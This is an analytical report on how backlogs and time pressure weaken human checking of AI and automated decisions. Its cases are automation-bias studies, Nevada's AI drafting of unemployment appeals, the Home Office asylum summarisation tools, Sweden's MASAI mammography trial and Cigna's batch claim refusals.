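Promotion changes other things too, so the time allowance may not be the whole explanation. Examiners gain experience, and at the top grades they can sign off decisions without a supervisor. Experience alone does not explain the pattern, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and then tended to fall while an examiner stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at grade 14, the rate was about seven percentage points lower than at the start of that grade. Changes in formal supervision don't fully explain the pattern either, because grant rates also rose at earlier promotions,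 where formal supervision stays the same. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax their oversight before the top grades, in which case weaker supervision would account for part of the effect.

Frakes and Wasserman accept that the patent office has some reason to expect promoted examiners to work faster, but they argue that it cuts examiners' hours per application by more than their gain in skill justifies. They estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as many hours per application as a grade 7 examiner.

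Courts and patent examiners drifted towards the outcome that needed the least justification. A judge who overturns a ruling usually has to write a longer opinion than one who upholds it, and an examiner who grants a patent doesn't have to defend a rejection. An office that refuses benefits unless the applicant proves a claim might drift towards refusals instead. When a reviewer checks an AI system's work, the easiest option is usually to accept the system's draft, which takes a click, whereas rejecting it means redoing the case.

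### Experts who check AI against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied automation bias under time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Doctors need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

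An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, correct AI advice moved an expert from a wrong answer to a right one.

The 7% understates how persuasive a wrong estimate was, because it is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The share must be higher among the cases where the AI could have misled the expert.

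Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 among the 280 judgements made with a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. But the errors in those reversals were larger under time pressure. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The evidence is weak because it compares two groups of only 19 widely scattered errors, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

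The stronger result is that the experts gave the AI's advice more weight when they faced a countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same research programme, reports almost the same figures, but it appears to use the same experiment and so adds no separate support.

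Relying on the AI also helped the experts on average. Alone, they missed the true percentage by 13.6 points without a countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2. Hurried experts with the AI were therefore slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without it. However, the AI round always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

### How much experience protects against wrong advice

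The danger is greater when the advice is wrong more often or sounds more authoritative. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

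Other studies of doctors also find that experience helps, but their results differ on how much. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong suggestions about ear infections misled medical students most but, overall, did not mislead doctors with 11 or more years of practice. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* summarises a randomised trial that found automation bias among physicians who used an advanced language model, including when its answers were wrong.

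These results concern bad advice and experience more than workload, but inexperience and heavy workloads can occur together. The state disability offices, for example, lost many of their examiners while their backlog grew. If experience protects against wrong advice in claims work, as it seems to in medicine, such an office would be less protected just as its need for AI grew.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they are checking. The pathologists felt surer of their answers with AI than without it, and those who felt surest while using it also relied on it most, but those who had been confident when working alone relied on it somewhat less. When a supervisor asks reviewers whether they feel comfortable with a tool, the ones who say yes may therefore be the ones who question it least.

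### When hurried people rely on AI less

Time pressure can also make people rely less on an automated aid, according to Rosbach and colleagues, who cite Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022). That paper describes two laboratory tests in which participants searched X-rays of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Participants made worse decisions when they had less time. An aid reduced this effect, but only if its advice appeared after they had made their own assessment. In most conditions, person and aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone.

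Older work with simulated drones found the opposite effect on reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants who had to find targets quickly depended more on an automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a related 2009 finding by Rice and Keller that operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried operators followed it and did at least as well.

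Following a machine more often is harmful only if the machine is wrong more often than the person who would otherwise overrule it. A reviewer who changes good drafts wastes time and adds errors, so less scrutiny is not always a loss. But an office can rely on this argument only if it knows how often the machine is wrong on that office's cases.

Some of the disagreement may come from how much effort an AI system requires of its user. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that overloaded people sometimes accept a system's recommendation to spare themselves mental effort, and sometimes stop using the system because it complicates the task. Researchers do not yet know why some people accept the recommendation and others avoid the system. A long explanation beside every recommendation could make avoidance more likely,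 because it gives reviewers more to read.

Using a tool more often also doesn't necessarily mean trusting its answers more. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan simulated missile strikes with an automated planner. Under time pressure, participants used the planner more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they approached the problem. An office that logs only how often staff open an AI tool would learn little about whether they question its answers.

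### From a countdown to a backlog

The court and patent records are strong evidence that people check less when they have less time per case, even in skilled jobs with legal consequences. The evidence on people who check AI is narrower. Rosbach and colleagues found that a countdown led experts to give the AI's estimate more weight, but experiments on other tasks showed that time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on AI.

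Unlike reviewers facing a backlog, participants in Rosbach and colleagues' countdown experiment had to answer for every image, so none of them could accept an AI estimate without looking at the image. The experimenters also set the time available, while in Bartolucci and Vivo's model the reviewer chooses how much time to spend and may choose none. The experiment therefore tests how far advice sways someone who looks at a case, but it does not test the review threshold. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, and that people may respond differently to a timer.

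The claim that a growing backlog makes reviewers pass more AI drafts unexamined is therefore an inference, though a fairly good one. A reviewer of AI drafts is short of time, like an appeals judge or a patent examiner, and accepting a draft is at least as easy as upholding a ruling. The effect could be weaker if reviewers distrust a tool, ignore its drafts and work from the file. It could also be weaker if the tool shows exactly where in the evidence each statement comes from, because that could make checking faster, which raises κ and lowers the threshold.

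An office could test the claim using records that many systems already keep of the time each reviewer spent on each draft, any changes the reviewer made, and the length of the queue that day. Comparing busy and quiet days could mislead, because busy days may bring harder cases. The best test would copy Huang's and look for a sudden rise in unrelated work, such as when colleagues are ill or another department sends over its files. If reviewers then spend less time on the same kinds of draft and change fewer of them, the queue is probably the reason. Deciding a sample of those drafts again would show whether the changes reviewers didn't make would have corrected errors.

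## How a backlog changes the standard for adopting a tool: unemployment appeals and asylum claims

A backlog can also affect whether an institution decides that an AI tool is good enough to use, because each month of further testing is another month of waiting for the people in the queue. Nevada's unemployment agency and the British Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, both turned to generative AI during a backlog. Both backlogs had shrunk considerably by the time staff began using the tools.

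### Nevada: from 40,000 appeals to a contract

When the pandemic shut Nevada's hospitality industry in 2020, weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The backlog of appeals against benefit decisions passed 40,000. A state employee called a referee hears each appeal and writes a decision. Carl Stanfield, the agency's head of IT, argued that Nevada could not simply hire more referees, because the job requires specialised knowledge of state and federal law.

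Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* traces the project to a sales call with Google in about September 2023. The agency ran dozens of tests on hearing transcripts and then agreed to a $1 million contract, which a state board approved in August 2024. The tool reads the transcript and the evidence, looks up Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling. The referee signs or revises the draft, and the agency investigates any disagreement.

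Officials had a reasonable case for adopting the tool. Stanfield said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that a referee took three hours on average to write a decision, while the AI took five minutes. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, argued that faster decisions help claimants, some of whom had been waiting since the pandemic. Stanfield also wanted the state to be ready for the next surge.

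### What 90% accuracy meant

The contract required 90% of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the agency tested the tool on old appeals and wanted the final rate to be a little higher.

A tool that was exactly 90% accurate would produce 4,000 wrong drafts in a backlog of 40,000 appeals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the referees catch. If they caught three quarters, 1,000 of the decisions sent out, or 2.5%, would be wrong. Referees working alone might make more or fewer errors than that. Amy Perez, a former federal official who worked on modernising unemployment systems, told Gizmodo that agencies should deploy such tools only if they are at least as good as a human. Agencies can't tell from the 90% requirement whether a tool meets that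 standard, because the requirement includes no matching figure for referees working alone.

The state workers who judged the rulings know the law, but they work for the agency that bought the tool, and any mistake they share with the tool would count as a correct answer. If they read the AI's ruling before forming their own view, automation bias could also raise the score. A stricter test would have referees decide the same appeals without seeing the AI's answer, and another person settle disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

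The number of tests also matters. Suppose the agency ran 50 before it signed and the tool got 45 right. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Dozens of tests are enough to justify a longer trial, but too few to show reliably whether a tool meets a 90% standard.

The agency kept testing the tool after it signed the contract, and it found serious errors. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents in an appeal. A referee can look up a doubtful citation but can't tell from the draft that a document was left out. Sewell said that the agency had fixed both problems and that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". In March 2026, about 19 months after the board approved the contract, the agency was still preparing to introduce the tool. It had spent about $1.1 million of an expected $2.6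 million.

Poor results delayed the rollout, so the accuracy requirement had some effect. The agency also abandoned a separate AI project for invoices because it did not deliver the promised benefits. Judging by these two decisions, managers seem to have been unwilling to accept just any tool to clear the backlog.

### How much time the Nevada tool saves

By March 2026 the agency was giving a fuller estimate, in which the AI takes five minutes and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. It estimated that a decision without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

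| Appeal | Without AI | AI plus 10-minute review | AI plus 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Fairly simple | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Average in 2024 | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |

A referee can do other work while the AI runs, so the only staff time used is the 10 to 30 minutes of review. But the AI saves no time on the simplest appeals unless the referee checks the draft in less than ten minutes. Stanfield's 2025 figures assumed that the AI would take two minutes and the referee's check three to five.

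The tool could save hours on long appeals, but those are also the appeals that a short review covers least. Stanfield said that a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, that would produce a transcript of roughly 45,000 words, which takes about three hours to read. A referee with 30 minutes has to rely mostly on memory. Stanfield answers that the referees ran the hearing themselves and know what to look for. That is a real protection that many reviewers of AI drafts lack, but it weakens if the referee gets the draft after a week of other hearings.

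Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". The agency's own figures support her claim for simple appeals. For long appeals, the tool saves a lot of time even with a half-hour review, but that may not be long enough to find what the AI left out.

State Senator Skip Daly warned that staff would get used to the tool and then comfortable with it. State Senator Dina Neal objected that claimants' appeals go through the system without their consent. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process designed for speed.

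If the AI invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, a court may also be unable to correct the error. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own.

Nevada does not appear to have published any results from live use as of December 2026. The agency should at least be able to report what share of drafts referees changed, because it promised to investigate every disagreement. But a low share would not prove that the drafts were good, since the referees might have stopped questioning them.

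### Who cleared Nevada's backlog

The number of outstanding appeals had fallen to just over 10,000 by mid-2024 and, according to Sewell, to under 5,000 by that September. In May 2025 Stanfield credited the AI, telling Route Fifty that the agency was "pretty much caught up" and describing the tool as if referees were already using it. But ten months later The Nevada Independent reported that the rollout was still weeks away. The later account is probably right, because it is more detailed and includes the agency's reasons for the delay. If so, the agency cleared most of its backlog without the tool, despite Stanfield's argument that more staff were not the answer.

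### The Home Office cuts its checks before it has an AI tool

In Britain, scrutiny fell first. The prime minister had promised to clear the "legacy" backlog of older asylum claims, and the Home Office cut it by 82% between June 2022 and November 2023. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an official watchdog, found that it had done so "at all costs". The inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, found that the department had sacrificed routine quality checks for productivity. Withdrawn claims made up 22% of all decisions in the period, and only one of those withdrawals went through formal quality assurance. In its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024), the Home Office maintained that it had sped up processing while protecting the integrity of the system.

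It also quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing whether they had the skills for the job, and many soon left. At the end of that year, 97,787 cases still needed an initial decision.

### What the Home Office pilots measured

The department then tried out two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. The figures below come from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

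| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26, then 6 | 39 |

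Caseworkers spent an average of about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and 49 minutes with it, a saving of 23 minutes, or 32%. Caseworkers reported their own times. The department chose the participating offices because they were available, so those offices may not have been typical.

The survey evidence on the summaries is thin. Only 13% of users replied in the second phase, and the Home Office left those answers out. The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. If those figures come from the 26 usable replies, as they appear to, they represent six people and 17 people. The policy-search survey had a better response, and 79% were confident that the tool represented the official information accurately, while 5% were not confident.

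Reviewers also graded a sample of decisions from each pilot. They found a similar share of sound decisions with and without the tools, and the Home Office concluded that neither tool affected quality. But pilots of this size could detect only a large effect. Even if reviewers had graded all 429 cases in the summarisation pilot and found about half satisfactory, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in either direction. Because they graded only some of the cases, an even larger fall in quality could have gone unnoticed.

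A baseline of about half of decisions being satisfactory is realistic. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that only 51% of decisions were satisfactory in routine checks between April 2024 and March 2025, against a target of 75%. Most of the others probably reached the right outcome but contained significant errors, while about 7% received the lowest grade, mainly because the outcome was probably wrong. Finding no change from that baseline is weak reassurance.

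### Why screened summaries make a poor test

Technical specialists read every AI summary before the caseworkers did. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went through the ordinary process. This protected the claimants in the pilot and was a responsible way to use an untested tool. But it means the pilot tested the AI system together with specialists who checked all its work.

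Every result for the summarisation tool depends on that specialist's review. Caseworkers saved 23 minutes on summaries that a specialist had already approved, and the figure does not include the specialist's time. Decision quality stayed about the same, and caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but specialists had already removed the known bad summaries, which were the most likely to mislead them.

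The pilot therefore could not measure how often caseworkers notice that a summary is flawed. Without the specialists, that rate matters most. If 9% of summaries are flawed, fewer than 1% of cases are affected when caseworkers catch nine in ten of the flawed summaries, but 6% are affected when they catch one in three. The tool made errors harder to catch because its summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

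The Home Office could have measured, without harming any claimant, how many errors in the summaries made it into decisions. Caseworkers could have received every summary, including the flawed ones, while specialists held back any decision based on a flawed summary until somebody had checked that decision against the transcript.

The evaluation described its findings as indicative and recommended that the department fix the known limitations before a full rollout, monitor the tools closely and evaluate them again afterwards. But on the day it was published, the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reported that the Home Office would expand its use of AI to reduce delays, cut accommodation costs and speed up deportations.

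### Is the summarisation tool in use?

The policy-search tool had reached all caseworkers by July 2025, and the summarisation tool followed in late April 2026. Official statements that month appear to contradict one another because the summarisation tool became operational between them. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament on 20 April (Norris, 2026), described both tools as "in use" but added that the department had not yet rolled out the summarisation tool. On 28 April, Norris told Parliament that it had become operational the day before. Both tools were still in use in late October 2026.

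Norris was less definite about monitoring. Experts were testing the policy-search tool, and staff could already report its errors to a dedicated inbox. For the summarisation tool, which had just gone live, the same arrangements were still "being set out".

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, spent six months obtaining details through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* concludes that the Home Office no longer has every AI summary checked. Home Office experts examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed at the first stage, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed again. The share judged unfit was therefore between 15% and 22%,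 compared with 9% in the pilot.

The comparison is rough because the experts may have marked the summaries differently in the pilot. At least one difference would make the newer rate look too low. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, found that the new marking form scores whether a summary leaves out important facts, but that a poor score there cannot make the summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary.

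Open Rights Group estimates that experts checked about 0.3% of the summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on average caseload, and the true number may be much lower. Even with a third as many summaries, the experts would have checked fewer than 1%. The inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in the same four months. If caseworkers had received only 10,000 summaries and 15% were unfit, they would have had 1,500 to report. Voluntary reporting always misses cases, as Illingworth notes, but a gap that large suggests that caseworkers either overlook bad summaries or don't report them.

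For the policy-search tool, experts had stopped testing altogether by August.

### The government's defence and the legal challenge

The government's main reply is that the tools only assist caseworkers. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

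That reply is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes came from the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, so the summary saves time to the extent that it replaces the transcript. A more charitable explanation is that a good summary tells caseworkers what to expect and helps them read the full text faster, and some pilot users did call the summary a refresher. The department could find out by recording how much of each transcript caseworkers open and for how long.

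In March 2026 three barristers argued that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum claims are probably unlawful. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) contains their opinion, and EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises it. Their clearest objection is that claimants do not know about the AI and never see its summary of their interview, even though they know what they said and could spot an omission. The barristers also argue that the Home Office may have breached its duty to inquire adequately before adopting the tools, including into whether other methods could save as much time. A caseworker who relies on a faulty summary may also miss relevant evidence or base a refusal on an error of fact.

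A campaign group commissioned this advice, which does not bind the government as a court ruling would. Outsiders can do little to test either side's claims. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the department could withhold further details of the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

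There is no sign so far that decisions are faster overall. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly average of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These changes may be unrelated to the tool, since staff numbers and the mix of cases also affect output. The Home Office has not yet shown that the minutes saved in the pilot reduce applicants' waiting times.

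### Was the backlog the cause or the justification?

A backlog causes an institution to adopt a tool if the institution would otherwise have gone without it or demanded better evidence first. If managers wanted the tool anyway, the backlog is only a justification that makes the decision easier to defend. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which happened, because officials will talk about people waiting in both cases.

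In Nevada, the backlog probably helped to start the project, but it can hardly explain the rollout in 2026, when most of the backlog had cleared. By then the agency had a contract, had already spent money and wanted to be ready for the next crisis. Preparing for a crisis is a reasonable motive, since a quiet period is the best time to test a tool carefully. But it differs from the reason officials first gave, and it would justify delaying the rollout for as long as the tests required.

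The British backlog had also shrunk, from 97,787 cases at the end of 2023 to below the department's target of 50,000 in November 2025, five months before the summarisation tool went live. But there was still a queue. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, gives a higher figure of 64,426 awaiting an initial decision in 2025, more than half of them for over six months. The government also pays to house many claimants while they wait, so it would have made the same decision whether it wanted to shorten the queue or save money.

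The best support for the idea that the backlog lowered the standard of evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, when the Home Office cut quality checks to clear claims, with no AI involved. By 2026 the pressure had eased and the department had had a year to act on its own evaluation, yet it launched the summarisation tool with the monitoring unfinished. A long-standing habit of putting output first explains this better than urgency alone, and Tuckett found signs of such a habit going back to at least 2020. In the inspectorate's 2025 survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. A backlog may have created or strengthened this habit, which then outlasted the backlog.

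The business case from before the purchase would be better evidence than officials' statements of whether the backlog caused the purchase or was only used to justify it. If the queue was the real reason, the business case should forecast how much the tool would shorten waits and compare it with other remedies. In Nevada, an obvious alternative would be simpler rules. The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI*, an opinion piece by the IT manager David Colborne, argues that the real obstacle is the amount of regulation, which exceeds 7,000 pages at the federal level alone.

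Every American state handles unemployment appeals, and their backlogs differ, so researchers could compare states. If states with longer backlogs adopt AI sooner or accept lower accuracy, the backlog is probably a cause of adoption, but if adoption depends more on which states a supplier approached, the backlog is probably a justification for it. Researchers could also compare the tests that managers in one agency required for tools that serve a queue with the tests they required for other tools.

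It would also be useful to know how caseworkers use the time the tools save. The Home Office raised their productivity targets in July 2025, by which time the policy-search tool had reached every asylum office. Tuckett does not connect the two events, and in the inspectorate's survey only 40% of respondents who rated the AI tools they had used said the tools made them more productive. But if higher targets take up whatever time the tools save, caseworkers will have no more time to check a summary against the transcript than they had when the backlog was at its worst.

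## Healthcare: delegation after a trial and delegation without one

Breast-screening programmes are short of radiologists, and AI can take over some of the mammogram reading. Researchers in southern Sweden tested one way of doing this in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. American health insurers also have huge numbers of cases, and some automated part of the work of refusing payment without a comparable public trial.

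### How AI replaces a second reader

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Most of the mammograms radiologists read come from healthy women, since the Swedish programme finds cancer in only about five of every 1,000. A British workforce census found a 29% shortfall in radiology consultants while demand for imaging was growing by 8%, according to the trade publication Healthcare in Europe.

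The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a way to skip most second readings. A commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI therefore replaced the second reader for more than 90% of the women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

The radiologists could see the score while reading the mammograms. On those that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to switch on the marks only after studying the image without them. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a case was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

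### What the Swedish trial found

The hospital's image system randomly assigned the women to two groups. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. The screening results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The two rows on interval cancers and sensitivity come from the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

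| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, they estimated that AI saved one radiologist 4.6 months of reading for the first 80,000 women in the trial.

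Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because some are cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The result narrowly met the trial's target because the top of that range was just below 1.20.

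A gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, so Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers overstates the evidence. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The table shows that screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening or later, in which case AI allowed those women to be treated earlier. Others might never have caused harm, which would make their treatment unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. These results are reassuring, but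 the next screening round will be a better test, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI found them early.

The radiologists did not simply follow the system, although laboratory studies have found automation bias in their profession. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

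The researchers had also decided in advance that they could stop the trial after 80,000 women if AI-supported reading found only three cancers per 1,000, compared with the five that double reading normally found. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000. During the trial, they also watched the recall rate, since a drop could have been an early sign that readers were missing cancers.

### What the trial does not settle

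Mostly experienced radiologists read all the mammograms at one site in Malmö, and the images came from one make of X-ray machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found that the accuracy of AI working alone varied widely. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.89, but the likely range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review recommends that each programme test the software locally.

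Software also changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening misses. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that they could run later versions on them. Those runs will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores.

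It is also unclear how using AI affects readers' skills over the years. The gain in detection grew from 20% after 80,000 women to 29% by the end of the trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more. But Lång and colleagues warned that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance. The trial's readers also kept doing ordinary double reading for the control group, which gave them regular practice without AI. Radiologists in a programme that uses AI for every woman would not get that practice.

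A programme that is still short of staff may want to drop the remaining reader for the mammograms that the AI scores as lowest risk, but MASAI did not test this arrangement, and its results are no evidence that it is safe. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 readings. Leaving those mammograms unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining work and missed six of the 244 cancers that AI-supported screening found. It would also have removed the person most likely to notice if a software update or a new X-ray machine made the scores unreliable. The programme might then learn of the fault only from interval cancers, up to two years later.

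### Screening programmes in 2026

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called the bar for starting "rather low", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. In 2023 she and her colleagues had set a further condition, a system for monitoring the algorithm's performance. Maintaining such a system is much harder than connecting the software, and a short-staffed region could start using AI without monitoring it.

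Other countries are moving at different speeds. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a study of Transpara working with one or two radiologists. *Advancing screening in Ireland*, from Ireland's health service (the HSE), sets out a plan to introduce AI between 2026 and 2029, starting with breast screening.

Britain is running its own trial first. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced the trial, called EDITH, that February, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date, but recruitment began in November 2026. Zhang (2026) writes in the Xinhua news agency report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

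EDITH should answer some of the questions MASAI left open. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), about 30 centres will screen 660,000 women. The researchers will randomly assign each centre one of several AI tools, and each clinic day to double reading, AI as a replacement for the second reader, or AI triage like MASAI's. They will compare results by ethnicity and breast density, and will record how long readers have been working and how many images they read in a batch. They also plan to develop a method for monitoring the software after a national rollout.

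About 2.1 million British women attend screening each year, so if MASAI's gain carried over, waiting for the trial would mean missing roughly 3,000 cancers a year that screening with AI would find. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* also warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. But women continue to get double reading in the meantime, so waiting for evidence is easier than it would be if screening had stopped.

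### How insurers refuse claims

An American health insurer can refuse to pay at two points. Before treatment, it may require prior authorisation, in which the doctor sends a request and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. After treatment, the insurer checks the claim against its rules. Software or a nurse can approve simple cases, while a doctor usually signs refusals on medical grounds. The patient can appeal to the insurer and then, in most plans, to an outside reviewer.

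Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to review claims after treatment. The system checked whether the procedure on a claim was on Cigna's list of accepted procedures for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could sign the refusal in a batch, without opening the patient's file. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

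That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is simple code-matching for common, inexpensive procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. It also pointed out that a check after treatment cannot deny anyone care. Such a check can still leave the patient with the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a class action over the system and let other parts continue.

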